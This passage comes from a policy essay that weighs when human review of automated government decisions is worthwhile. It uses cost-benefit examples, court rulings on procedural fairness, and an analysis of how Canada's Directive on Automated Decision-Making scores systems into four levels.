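Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, as Huq feared they would in Catherine Taylor's case. Let *w* be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses, *M* the harm of each reversal and *D* the average harm of waiting for the review. Review now pays when

*e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × w × M + D*

Suppose the reviewer wrongly reverses one correct disability withdrawal in a hundred, so that the agency keeps paying 9,000 euros a year to someone who no longer qualifies. If a euro wrongly paid is as bad as a euro wrongly withheld, these reversals cost 88.20 euros per case. The gain from review then falls from 90 euros to 1.80, less than the ten euros a review costs. It seems more reasonable to give the reversals less weight, because the public budget can absorb the loss more easily than the recipient can. If they count half as much, the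 gain from review exceeds its cost by 35.90 euros.

When the two kinds of error are equally harmful, a reviewer who reverses more correct decisions than wrong ones does net harm, and the harm grows with the stakes. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a reviewer corrects half of those errors, she does net harm when she also reverses more than about 1 per cent of the correct decisions. If the software is wrong in only 0.2 per cent of cases, that threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful as the software improves, and a rule that reserves them for the highest-stakes decisions can make matters worse if they are not careful enough.

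Waiting matters most when someone is applying for money. Suppose the software sets 2 per cent of housing allowances 30 euros a month too low and an official corrects half of these errors. The review then gains applicants an average of 3.60 euros each over a year. If each day without a decision harms an applicant by one euro, a four-day wait outweighs that gain, even before staff costs are counted. The authority could avoid the wait by paying first and having an official check later, but the applicant might then have to repay money she has already spent.

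The recipient of the disability benefit loses nothing by waiting if the agency keeps paying her until an official decides. It can therefore be more efficient to approve benefits automatically and have a human review withdrawals, even when the sums are the same.

### A million parking fines

If a city issues a million 80-euro fines and 2 per cent are wrong, it wrongly fines 20,000 drivers a total of 1.6 million euros. Reviewing every fine would still be wasteful, because it would cost ten million euros and prevent 800,000 euros of harm. The cost and benefit of individual review both rise in proportion to the number of fines. System oversight is different, because testing and repairing the software costs about as much for a thousand fines as for a million.

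The city could instead have an official check a random sample of 200 fines a month, or offer human review on request. If 30 per cent of the wrongly fined drivers and 1 per cent of the others object, the official receives 15,800 objections, of which 6,000 are justified. Assume that she corrects 80 per cent of these errors instead of half, because the drivers have told her what to look for.

| Method | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Wrong fines prevented or cancelled | Harm avoided |
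|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fine | 1,000,000 | €10,000,000 | 10,000 | €800,000 |
| On request | 15,800 | €158,000 | 4,800 | €384,000 |
| Monthly sample, unrelated errors | 2,400 | €24,000 | 24 | €1,920 |
| Monthly sample, one shared fault repaired after a month | 2,400 | €24,000 | about 18,300 | about €1,470,000 |

Human review on request is worth the cost even for an 80-euro fine, because contested fines are more likely to be wrong than fines in general. About 38 per cent of contested fines are wrong, so each review prevents 24 euros of harm on average. But 15,200 wrong fines remain, and in 14,000 of those cases the driver never objected.

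The drivers also bear part of the cost. Finnish law allows automated decisions about individuals only if they can demand a correction free of charge, according to *Adoption decision* by the Finnish pension insurer Varma, but objecting still takes time. If each objection takes a driver an hour, which she values at 15 euros, the 15,800 objections cost drivers 237,000 euros. Adding the officials' time brings the total to 395,000 euros, slightly more than the harm avoided. People who don't understand how an authority reached a decision may also not know when to complain, according to India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, a reposted University of Helsinki release. A driver usually knows whether she parked in the street on the notice, but someone whose housing allowance is 30 euros too low may have no reason to suspect it.

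Software can also identify the cases most likely to contain errors. Huergo Lora reports that Spanish authorities use generative AI to examine documents from subsidy recipients and flag doubtful cases for a human. Suppose a similar filter flags 5 per cent of cases and these contain 80 per cent of the errors. Then 32 per cent of the flagged cases are wrong, and reviewing a flagged parking fine gains 12.80 euros. Only 0.4 per cent of the unflagged cases are wrong, but reviewing an unflagged disability withdrawal gains about 19 euros. With a filter this good, officials should review the flagged fines and all the withdrawals.

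### When many errors have one cause

A program that misapplies a rule gets every affected file wrong, not just the files one mistaken official would have handled. Huergo Lora acknowledges this, saying that faulty programming has led Alfa Premium to miscalculate some pensions and that pensioners have had the errors corrected on appeal, as they did when officials made the mistakes. In October 2025 a more serious allegation circulated, that an error in the system had wrongly refused pensions and forced people into appeals lasting up to six or eight months. Maldita.es' *Jubilados denuncian que un fallo en la Seguridad Social ha provocado retrasos* (2025) records it as a claim that the fact-checking site had not yet investigated. According to the claim, the authority says it has resolved the reported case.

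Errors with a shared cause are more dangerous but easier to correct together. Suppose all 20,000 wrong fines come from software that misreads one style of number plate. An official who checks 200 fines and notices half of the errors among them has an 87 per cent chance of noticing at least one. Engineers can then repair the fault, and the city can search its records for earlier fines it caused. If the errors are unrelated, because one driver had a copied plate and another stopped to help a pedestrian, finding one does not help to correct the others. Sampling can replace individual review for shared faults, but not for mistakes that depend on the facts of a single case. It would be a poor substitute in disability cases where the outcome depends on a missing hospital record.

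Sampling can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one fine in 10,000 would affect a hundred drivers in a million, but a sample of 200 fines has a 2 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require a sample of about 30,000. The city can improve its chances of finding such faults by testing the software on invented cases and sampling separately from groups in which errors seem likely, such as drivers with foreign plates.

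The sample also has to include refusals. Huergo Lora, in *El uso de algoritmos y su impacto en los datos personales*, uses bank loans to illustrate the difficulty. A bank that lends to someone on an algorithm's advice will find out whether she repays, but if it refuses her, it may never know whether the refusal was a mistake. A benefits agency that investigates only the people it pays will likewise find overpayments but miss wrongful refusals.

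Reviewing decisions individually may do little to correct errors that the software repeats across files. Huergo Lora warns that officials sometimes have to use a program that departs from the law, and that its convenience discourages them from checking the result. A reviewer who relies on the software's screen and calculation will repeat its mistake in every file.

An average error rate can also hide how errors cluster over time. Imagine a program that normally makes no mistakes but has a 5 per cent chance each year of developing a fault that spoils 40 per cent of its decisions. Its average error rate is 2 per cent. In most years reviewing its parking fines would achieve nothing, but in a year with the fault each review would gain 16 euros. If the program issued a million fines that year, 400,000 would be wrong, and the office that handles objections could not cope. It makes more sense to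 sample decisions continuously and to stop issuing fines, or send them to officials, when the sample reveals a fault.

### Harms without a price, and who bears them

*L* is easy to estimate for a parking fine and hard to estimate for a lost home or a false accusation of fraud, but the calculation doesn't always need an exact figure. If the break-even harm is 1,000 euros, an official only has to judge whether the error is worse than losing that amount. Most people would probably say that a false accusation of fraud is worse, even if the penalty is 50 euros. The formula can therefore include stigma and distress, but not a duty to hear someone that would exist even if the hearing never changed a decision.

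The calculation can also take account of a person's means. If each euro lost by a driver who earns 800 euros a month counts ten times as much as a euro lost by one who earns 8,000, the lower earner's 80-euro fine does 800 euros' worth of harm. Reviewing it gains 8 euros, which is still less than the review costs, but the gain would exceed the cost if the error rate were 3 per cent instead of 2.

A harder objection is that the authority keeps the savings while individuals bear the errors. The city pays ten euros for each review and, when the official cancels a fine, loses 80 euros in revenue. If it considers only its own budget, it has no reason to review any fine, however many are wrong. A legislator can impose a duty to review or make the city compensate people for its mistakes. Compensation has to exceed the harm if many people never claim it. If three in ten wrongly fined drivers claim,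 the city must pay each of them about 267 euros, including the refund, to face an average cost of 80 euros per wrong fine, and the other seven still receive nothing.

Sweden's public representative for social insurance can contest decisions without waiting for the affected person to notice a mistake. According to Försäkringskassan's *Allmänna ombudets årliga rapport 2025*, the representative appealed 103 decisions in 2025, including some that raised systematic problems. One ruling can clarify the law for many similar cases, so the number of appeals may understate their effect. But the report also mentions long delays in the administrative courts, and faulty software could keep producing wrong decisions while a test case waits.

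## How courts match procedural protection to what is at stake

Courts weighed the harm of a wrong decision against the burden of preventing it long before authorities used software to make decisions. Those older cases concern hearings, reasons and appeals, and people made all the decisions in dispute. Supporters of proportional rules can cite them as precedent only if their reasoning also applies to whether a human decides at all.

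### Two American benefit cases

In the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), twenty New Yorkers challenged how officials stopped welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss it with her and could then recommend ending the payments. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. She could send a written statement but could not appear in person. If the senior official also agreed, the payments stopped at once, and only then could she have a full hearing. The rules required one within ten working days of her request, but the officials' side conceded that this did not happen in practice.

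The Court held that the state had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. How much protection a person is due depends on how serious the loss is, and on whether her interest in avoiding it outweighs the government's interest in acting quickly. Unlike a dismissed civil servant or a taxpayer who loses an exemption, someone on welfare has nothing else to live on, so she cannot wait for an appeal. The Court accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and would probably never recover the money. The recipient had to be able to speak to the decision-maker, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to give reasons and could not have taken part in the decision under review. The hearing did not need a complete record or formal findings, because a fuller hearing would follow.

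Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that no one could tell how the Court would strike the balance in the next case. He also predicted that authorities would investigate applicants for longer before paying them anything, because stopping the payments had become so difficult. A rule that requires a human decision before withdrawing a benefit but not before refusing one would create the same incentive.

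Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed the interests and ruled that the government could end disability benefits without first holding a hearing. George Eldridge received benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that he appeared to have recovered. He disputed this by letter, but the agency confirmed its finding and his benefits ended. He argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing first.

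The Court said that three factors determine what procedure is due:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require.

These three factors correspond roughly to the harm *L*, the error and correction rates *e* and *d*, and the cost *c* in the earlier formula for when a review is worthwhile. Eldridge lost on all three. His benefit did not depend on financial need, so people in his position might have savings, a working spouse or welfare to fall back on. The decision rested mainly on medical reports, which are easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty. And the cost of extra hearings might come out of the money available for deserving claimants.

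The first of these findings is the most doubtful. After benefits ended, a recipient waited more than a year for a hearing and a decision. The Court cites 1965 figures in a footnote showing that half of disabled workers' families had liquid assets of 940 dollars or less, about a third of these families' median yearly income. According to Justice William Brennan's dissent, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. The majority's reasoning made little allowance for such a case, since it based procedural rules on "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

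The Court thus measured the stakes by the type of benefit, not the recipient's circumstances. This spares an agency from assessing hardship case by case, but it treats a recipient without savings the same as one with a wealthy spouse. Someone who lives on the 9,000-euro disability benefit alone would get the lighter procedure if the programme were open to rich and poor alike.

The error rate, which affects how much an earlier hearing would help, was also in dispute. It ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on how it was counted. The high figure covered only decisions that people had appealed after a first reconsideration. The low figure was a share of all denials, but it left out mistakes corrected at that reconsideration and people who had wrongly lost benefits and never appealed. The Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling.

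### Canada and the European Court of Human Rights

In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the more important a decision is to a person's life, the stricter the procedural protection must be. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had lived in Canada without permission for more than a decade and had four children there. Facing deportation, she asked, on humanitarian grounds, to apply for permanent residence from within Canada. An immigration officer refused without giving reasons. The court also listed four other factors that affect how much protection is required: how closely the process resembles a court's, what the statute provides, what the person could legitimately expect, and which procedure the authority chose.

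Because the stakes were high, Baker was entitled to reasons, but not to an oral hearing, since she had been able to make her case in writing. The Court accepted a junior officer's notes as the reasons for the refusal. Although two people had considered her case, the Court quashed the refusal because the notes gave an impression of bias. In them, the officer linked her mental illness to the number of her children and predicted that she would be a strain on the welfare system.

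The European Court of Human Rights' *Jussila v. Finland* (2006) concerned a much smaller loss. The Finnish tax authorities imposed a ten per cent surcharge, amounting to 308.80 euros, on a taxpayer for errors in his VAT accounts. He complained that he had not had an oral hearing. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial and gives additional rights to anyone facing a criminal charge. Tax disputes do not count as civil cases under Article 6, so he could rely on it only if the surcharge counted as a criminal penalty.

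The European Court of Human Rights held that the tax surcharge was criminal in nature because it was meant to deter and punish, and that the small sum made no difference. But it said tax surcharges differ from the "hard core of criminal law", so fair-trial guarantees need not apply to them as strictly. It found that the written procedure had been fair. One judge dissented, finding it difficult to draw such distinctions where a fair trial was concerned.

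A tax surcharge differs from the hard core of criminal law largely because it carries less stigma, so the protection the Court requires depends on more than the sum involved. Classifying a surcharge as criminal has other effects too. In 2010 Finland's Supreme Court concluded from *Jussila* that the ban on trying someone twice for the same offence applied to tax surcharges, according to a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights.

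### Are benefit sanctions punishments?

Under Dutch law, benefit recipients who conceal income may be fined, while those who fail to look for work may lose part or all of their benefit. *Fairness in welfare* (2025), an article in the *European Journal of Social Security*, contrasts two Dutch cases. One recipient who failed to meet a work requirement lost the entire benefit for a month, starting the following month. Another, who was fined for not declaring all his stays abroad, got twelve months to pay.

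A fine can count as a criminal charge, but a benefit cut does not. To decide what is criminal, the European Court of Human Rights looks at how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the possible penalty. It treated a minor traffic offence as criminal in *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), and later did the same with a modest Turkish fine for failing to report employment to the social security office. Benefit cuts don't count as criminal because legislators frame them as corrections to an entitlement. A person can therefore have stronger procedural guarantees when facing an 80-euro traffic fine than when losing a month's income, which is the opposite of what would happen if protection depended on the stakes.

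*Fairness in welfare* proposes extending the guarantees of criminal proceedings to benefit sanctions by analogy. Under the presumption of innocence, the agency would have to prove that the recipient was at fault, which is especially useful when an automated alert started the case. A right to an interpreter would have helped a Spanish speaker in the Netherlands who lost benefits because of a statement taken in Dutch. With full judicial review, a court could reduce a benefit cut that was too large for a minor lapse.

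The article also sets out the drawbacks. More cases could overwhelm the courts, and the criminal label might add to the stigma of failing to meet a benefit condition. It would be odd to let someone who refuses to cooperate with a return-to-work plan invoke a right to silence. Free legal aid would probably remain rare, because in administrative cases the European Court requires it mainly when the person could lose her liberty.

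Most of the useful guarantees don't depend on whether a sanction is labelled criminal. In the interpreter case, the Dutch court ruled against the authority for not preparing its decision carefully enough. A legislator could likewise guarantee interpreters and full review without deciding whether skipping a job application resembles a crime. After *Jussila*, classifying benefit sanctions as criminal might achieve less than supporters hope, because a court could still place them outside the hard core of criminal law. The withdrawal of the disability benefit would remain outside the extended rule anyway, because the agency is not accusing the recipient of doing anything wrong.

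A right to contest a sanction also protects people less if they can use it only after the sanction takes effect. Legal Action Group's *Benefit sanctions and procedural fairness* describes a British system that sanctions first and hears appeals later, and cites a 2018 figure that 81 per cent of appeals against Universal Credit sanctions succeeded. That figure covers only people who appealed, so it does not show that most sanctions were wrong, but those who won had already gone without the money. Spijkstra (2025) argues that automation can make sanctions even harder to contest, because recipients can't easily identify bias in an algorithm they can't inspect.

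### Rulings on automated decisions

The French Constitutional Council's decision 2018-765 DC generally allowed fully automated decisions. As noted earlier, it banned self-revising algorithms as the sole basis for individual decisions, and it also set other conditions. The authority must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request. The algorithm may not decide alone if explaining those features would reveal a protected secret, or if the decision is based on sensitive data, such as health data. If the person objects, the authority must decide again without relying solely on the algorithm.

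None of these conditions depends on the size of the loss, so a driver and a benefit recipient have the same right to human review on request. De Bellis reports that French law exempts the source code of tax-fraud algorithms from disclosure. If the exemption also prevents the authority from explaining how the algorithm works, the condition on secrecy requires a person to take part in the decision.

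The EU Court of Justice required more in case C-817/19 (2022), on airline passenger data. Police units run passengers' records through software that looks for possible links to terrorism or serious crime, and EU law requires a person to check each match. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that the software had wrongly flagged at least five out of six of the people it identified. It required the authorities to set clear criteria for the check, keep a record of it, and prefer the reviewer's result when it differs from the software's. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human control.

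So many matches are false that checking every match is easy to justify on efficiency grounds. If a review costs ten euros and reviews correct half of all errors, as assumed earlier, review is worth its cost once a false match does more than 24 euros of harm. Human review on request would help little here, because passengers do not normally know that the software has flagged them.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the Idaho case on disability budgets, the federal court considered the formula's reliability as well as its secrecy. Assessors recorded each person's needs, and a program turned the results into an annual budget. The court found the program too unreliable to satisfy due process, partly because the state had built it on poor data. It ordered regular testing and help for people who contested their budgets. Although the stakes were very high for people who depended on this care, the court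 did not require an official to set each budget.

Later rulings have mostly strengthened the right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used the data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. Spain's Supreme Court in BOSCO (2025) and a Dutch court in SyRI (2020) also favoured openness. The EU Court's SCHUFA judgment and the rulings of Italy's Council of State deal more directly with when a person must take part.

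### Does the scale include the human?

*Mathews* provides the simplest argument that the duty to involve a human should depend on what is at stake. The Court considered the value and cost of any "additional or substitute procedural safeguards", and an official's attention is one such safeguard. On the earlier figures, reviewing every case was worth the cost for disability withdrawals but not for parking fines. The Supreme Court has also repeated that due process has no fixed content, which makes it difficult to insist on human review in all circumstances.

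Courts have allowed rules to replace part of an official's judgment. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court let the disability agency use a table to decide whether suitable jobs existed for a claimant, given her age, education, work experience and physical capacity. The European Court of Human Rights allows administrative authorities to punish minor offences if the person can then go to a court with full power to review the facts and the law. Because this condition concerns who hears the challenge, a fine issued by software could meet it.

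The opposing argument is that the courts never put a price on the first human because they never had to. Even the lightest procedure they accepted already included several people:

| Case | What the person wanted | Result | Who considered the case anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* | Oral hearing before welfare stopped | Required | Caseworker and supervisor, plus a senior official on request |
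| *Mathews* | Oral hearing before disability benefits stopped | Not required | Physician, trained evaluator and federal examiner |
| *Baker* | Oral hearing and reasons | Reasons only | Two immigration officers |
| *Jussila* | Oral hearing on a surcharge | Not required | Tax officials and judges |

The *Mathews* Court called an oral hearing unnecessary in reliance on a doctor and an evaluator having studied the file, so its judgment does not show that the procedure would have been fair without them. The guarantees also seem to assume that a person makes the decision. *Goldberg* valued oral hearings because a recipient can adapt her argument to what the decision-maker seems to find important, and *Baker* called for sensitivity and understanding in those who decide immigration cases. The Supreme Court stated the principle as "the one who decides must hear" in *Morgan v. United States* (1936),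 a dispute over fees at livestock markets.

Courts have assumed that a human makes the decision, but they have not ruled that one must, and they have rarely checked whether one did. When the *Morgan* dispute returned in 1941, the Supreme Court said that judges should not probe how the Secretary of Agriculture had reached his decision.

The Australian case *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how requiring human thought for a legal decision can harm the person affected. A tax officer had used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on a tax debt if the taxpayer paid a stated sum. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so the taxpayer lost the waiver. The dissenting judge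 thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to how authorities now make them. A legislator who wants to require human involvement should therefore make it a duty of the authority. If it is instead a condition for a decision to exist, the authority can disown what its software has sent out.

The older cases support human review on request, the minimum that the argument from dignity also favoured. Each procedure gave the affected person someone who could consider her objection and change the result, and the French decision preserves this for fully automated decisions. *Goldberg* adds that the review must come before the decision takes effect if the recipient could not survive the wait. On this reading, the stakes affect when the review takes place, but not whether it is available.

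A right to a hearing on request does not protect people who never ask for one. *Goldberg* required a hearing only for recipients who wanted one, and the city's lawyers pointed out that most did not challenge the end of their payments. A caseworker and a supervisor had at least considered those cases. If software replaced both, an agency could offer every recipient a hearing and still stop someone's benefits without anyone having opened the file. The Court cited research showing that few people who depend on welfare have the security and persistence that an appeal demands, and a recipient who is in hospital when the agency's letter arrives may be unable to ask for a hearing. This is a good reason to require a human decision when the loss would be severe, even if the recipient does not request one.

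## Canada's four-level rule, step by step

If an authority must provide a human decision whenever the loss would be severe, someone has to decide in advance which losses count as severe. Canada's federal government does this with a questionnaire. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019, requires federal departments to score an automated system before using it. The score determines which of four levels the system falls under, and at the upper two an official has to make the final decision. The directive belongs to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for departments.

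The directive's glossary describes procedural fairness as increasing or decreasing with the significance of a decision, much as the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Baker*. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report that does not represent the government's official view, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies say the directive extends established principles of human decision-making to automation. The courts had matched hearings and reasons to the stakes. The directive goes further by also using the stakes to determine whether a human decides at all.

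### Which systems it covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions for the directive to apply. The system must be used by a federal department, which must have developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020. The system must affect real clients, so tests don't count. It must contribute to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must also replace or assist human judgement.

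About 97 institutions count as departments. The Canada Revenue Agency's founding statute puts it outside the directive, so the rule does not cover federal tax demands. The directive does not apply to provinces or cities either, so the parking fine is also excluded. A department can also ask a federal review board to exempt it from particular requirements.

The condition about administrative decisions is broad enough to cover both a system that estimates the probability of fraud and one that only summarises a file for the official who will decide. A benefits agency therefore cannot avoid the directive by leaving the final decision to a person.

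The condition about judgement is much narrower. It excludes software that only performs calculations or applies straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, such as a minimum age of 18. The housing allowance software would probably be excluded, since it compares income and rent with fixed limits. The agency doesn't have to score the disability benefit software if it withdraws the benefit because the recipient earned more than a statutory limit, but it must if the software applies medical criteria that call for judgement, or rules that officials wrote from experience.

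Canada combines two of the competing rules. A department first asks whether the software affects human judgement, as under a discretion rule, and only then considers the stakes. That is reasonable when the law allows only one answer. But even then, the earnings record may belong to somebody else, and a recipient who loses 9,000 euros a year because of that mistake would have to rely on an ordinary appeal.

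### What each level requires

The table gives the main requirements in the directive's April 2023 wording, together with the score ranges.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | Software | At least one expert | None |
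| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A human | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, the department must also build specific points of human intervention into the process. Human involvement changes only once across the four levels, between Levels II and III. The rule for who decides therefore has a single threshold, set at about half of the available points. The requirements for expert review, training and approval increase more gradually.

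The wording does not stop an official from approving the software's recommendation without reading the file. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a stricter version for Levels III and IV, in which people would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and could override it. This is closer to a human decision, but it does not guarantee that the official has time to review the output or a complete file. The draft still let software decide alone at Levels I and II, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override its decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) said the change would clarify that humans remain involved even when the system decides.

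The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the aims were to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable, and improve testing and monitoring. The scoring instructions of May 2026 still list the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

### How a system gets its score

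The instructions are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The risk questions carry up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what it covers |
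|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Vulnerable clients, need for new legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, responsibilities |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its output or keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Type of decision and line of business |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, duration, reversibility |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, accuracy |

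The department then adds up its mitigation points, out of a maximum of 77. Consultations can earn up to 10 points, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy can earn the other 67. If the department gets at least 80 per cent of the maximum, which means 62 points, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. It could reach 62 without any points for consultation.

The final score, expressed as a percentage, determines the level. The percentage is presumably out of 169, the highest possible risk score, but the Secretariat does not state this in its instructions.

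Suppose a federal department wants software to decide whether to withdraw the disability benefit, and the rules involve enough judgement to bring the system within the directive. The department gives the system 40 points for impact, 8 for the type of decision, 25 for data, and 22 for the project, system and algorithm together. The total is 95 points, or 56 per cent, which is Level III, so an official must decide before anyone loses the benefit.

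If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the deduction reduces the score from 95 to 80.75, or 48 per cent, which is Level II. The software may then withdraw the benefit without an official. With 61 mitigation points the score would have stayed at 95, so one extra point removes the requirement for a human decision, although a recipient still stands to lose 9,000 euros a year. The deduction has the same effect for any system with a raw score between about 86 and 100.

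The weights can even leave a system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision at Level II. Those two areas give it 60 points, which comes to 36 per cent if it scores nothing elsewhere. A system with no points in those areas but the maximum everywhere else would have 109 points, or 64 per cent. That would put it at Level III, where a human decision is needed, and it would stay there even after the deduction.

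Neither extreme is likely in practice. A system that decides disability claims must use personal information, which adds points under data, and its clients' vulnerability adds points under project. The system would need only about 26 of the 109 points available outside impact and type of decision to reach Level III. But the extremes show how little the level depends on harm to the person, and data alone can add more points than impact.

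### Does the score measure the stakes?

A department should consider more than the stakes when deciding where to assign its officials. In the earlier formula for when a review is worthwhile, the harm that a reviewer prevents depends on the error rate as well as on the loss. Poor data and an algorithm that nobody can explain both make errors more likely or harder to notice, so the department should take them into account too.

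But the formula multiplies the error rate by the harm, whereas the questionnaire adds points for both. Under the formula, a review has no value if an error would do no harm, however bad the data. The questionnaire can still require a human decision about something trivial, because bad data can add enough points to the score. Some of the points also measure risks that an official cannot reduce by making the decision. If a system holds sensitive personal information, for example, having an official decide every case would not prevent someone from stealing the database.

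The 15 per cent deduction has a similar weakness. Testing the data may well reduce errors, which makes individual review less valuable. Suppose it halves the error rate for disability withdrawals, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors then prevents 45 euros of harm per case instead of 90. A review costs ten euros, well below that, so on the efficiency argument an official should still decide. Departments also earn some mitigation points for having a recourse process, although they must offer clients any applicable way to challenge a decision, whatever the system's level.

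A department could avoid these problems by keeping the questionnaire but using only the impact and decision points to decide whether a human must be involved. The system in the disability example scores 48 of those 60 points, or 80 per cent. Data and algorithm risks could still determine how much testing and expert review a system needs. The department would still have to choose a threshold, but good privacy measures could no longer remove the requirement for a human decision.

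Even then, the score would describe a system and not a person, because the department answers the questions about duration and reversibility once for everyone. A recipient who has a salary and savings gets the same level as one who would lose her home, just as the *Mathews* court based its judgment on typical disability claimants. The questions about vulnerable groups help if most recipients are poor, but they do little for the few poor people who use a service whose clients are mostly well off. A department could send anyone who reports hardship to an official and let software decide the other cases, though people who need that protection may not know to ask for it.

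Because the level applies to the whole system, it covers approvals as well as refusals. At Level III, a human must make the final decision even when everyone agrees that the applicant qualifies. The duty to explain is narrower. Under the wording that Bitar and colleagues reviewed, departments using systems at Levels II to IV had to explain decisions that denied a benefit or service or involved regulatory action.

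The questionnaire did not always include an explicit question about what would happen if the system were wrong. In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed asking how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, with answers from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". This question is close to the definition of stakes as the harm from a wrong decision. A department may miss this harm if it considers only the normal effects of its decisions, because it expects those decisions to be correct.

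### Who does the rating

The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire. This makes sense as a start, because the department knows the software and the clients, but it also has reasons to prefer a low score. In the April 2023 wording, moving from Level II to Level III means paying officials to make every final decision, putting employees through training courses and getting the deputy head's approval. These reasons can influence even an honest department, because whether the loss of a benefit has a "moderate" or a "high" impact is partly a matter of judgement. That judgement can determine whether an official has to make the final decision.

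The instructions make underrating more likely because a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on the risk questions, it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about its effects, such as what happens to people who lose a benefit. For example, a system with 90 points scores 53 per cent and needs a human decision. If the department does not know the answers behind six of those points, the score falls to 84, or just under 50 per cent, and the software may decide alone.

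The second assessment, before the system goes into use, gives the department a chance to fill such gaps. Outside experts then check the impact level by comparing the department's answers with the available evidence, the first step in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Because peer review starts at Level II, at least one expert should examine a Level III system wrongly placed at Level II, but a system wrongly placed at Level I does not get this check.

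The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before using the system. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why in its response to the reviewers. It must consider publishing that response but doesn't have to publish it. So the reviewers' influence depends largely on whether people outside the department read their findings.

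Departments must publish the assessment on the Open Government Portal, where anyone can read it. Karanicolas, in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, called the directive's transparency rules a "game-changer" for public debate. A disability organisation could use a published assessment to challenge a claim that losing a benefit is easily reversible. An individual recipient is much less likely to find the assessment in time to save her payments.

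### Published assessments and an immigration example

Bitar and colleagues counted only five assessments published since the directive took effect in 2019. They explained that the directive covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020, and that the pandemic had forced many departments to move staff and money elsewhere. Some departments might also not have known about the directive or which kinds of systems it covered. They expected the number to rise. Five assessments are too few to show how departments rate benefit systems or how often the deduction changes a level, and the count is now several years old.

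Immigration provides the best example of how a department can divide work between software and officials. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023), on the blog Administrative Law Matters, the legal scholar Paul Daly describes a system for temporary residence visas and sponsorship. Software sorts applications by complexity, approves the eligibility of applicants with simple files, and sends the more complex files to officers. It issues no refusals. The efficiency argument favoured a similar arrangement for benefits, in which software approves and people handle the doubtful cases.

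Daly doubts that this leaves the officers' judgement unaffected. Once the simple files are gone, officers see only the harder ones and may look at them more critically. They may even start out inclined to refuse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants do not qualify and the software approves 600 of the others. The officers now have 400 files, of which 100 deserve a refusal. An officer who used to refuse one file in ten should now refuse one in four. If she becomes suspicious of all the files, qualified applicants with unusual files will suffer, even though a human made every refusal.

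That effect is possible but has not been established. Daly accepts that it is very hard to tell whether the sorting influences officers, and says a court would face the same difficulty. Judges review the information the decision-maker had, which would not normally show how the software had changed the mix of files an officer received. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on automated decisions at Canada's immigration department, likewise argues that automation changes the process in ways that affect what judicial review can do.

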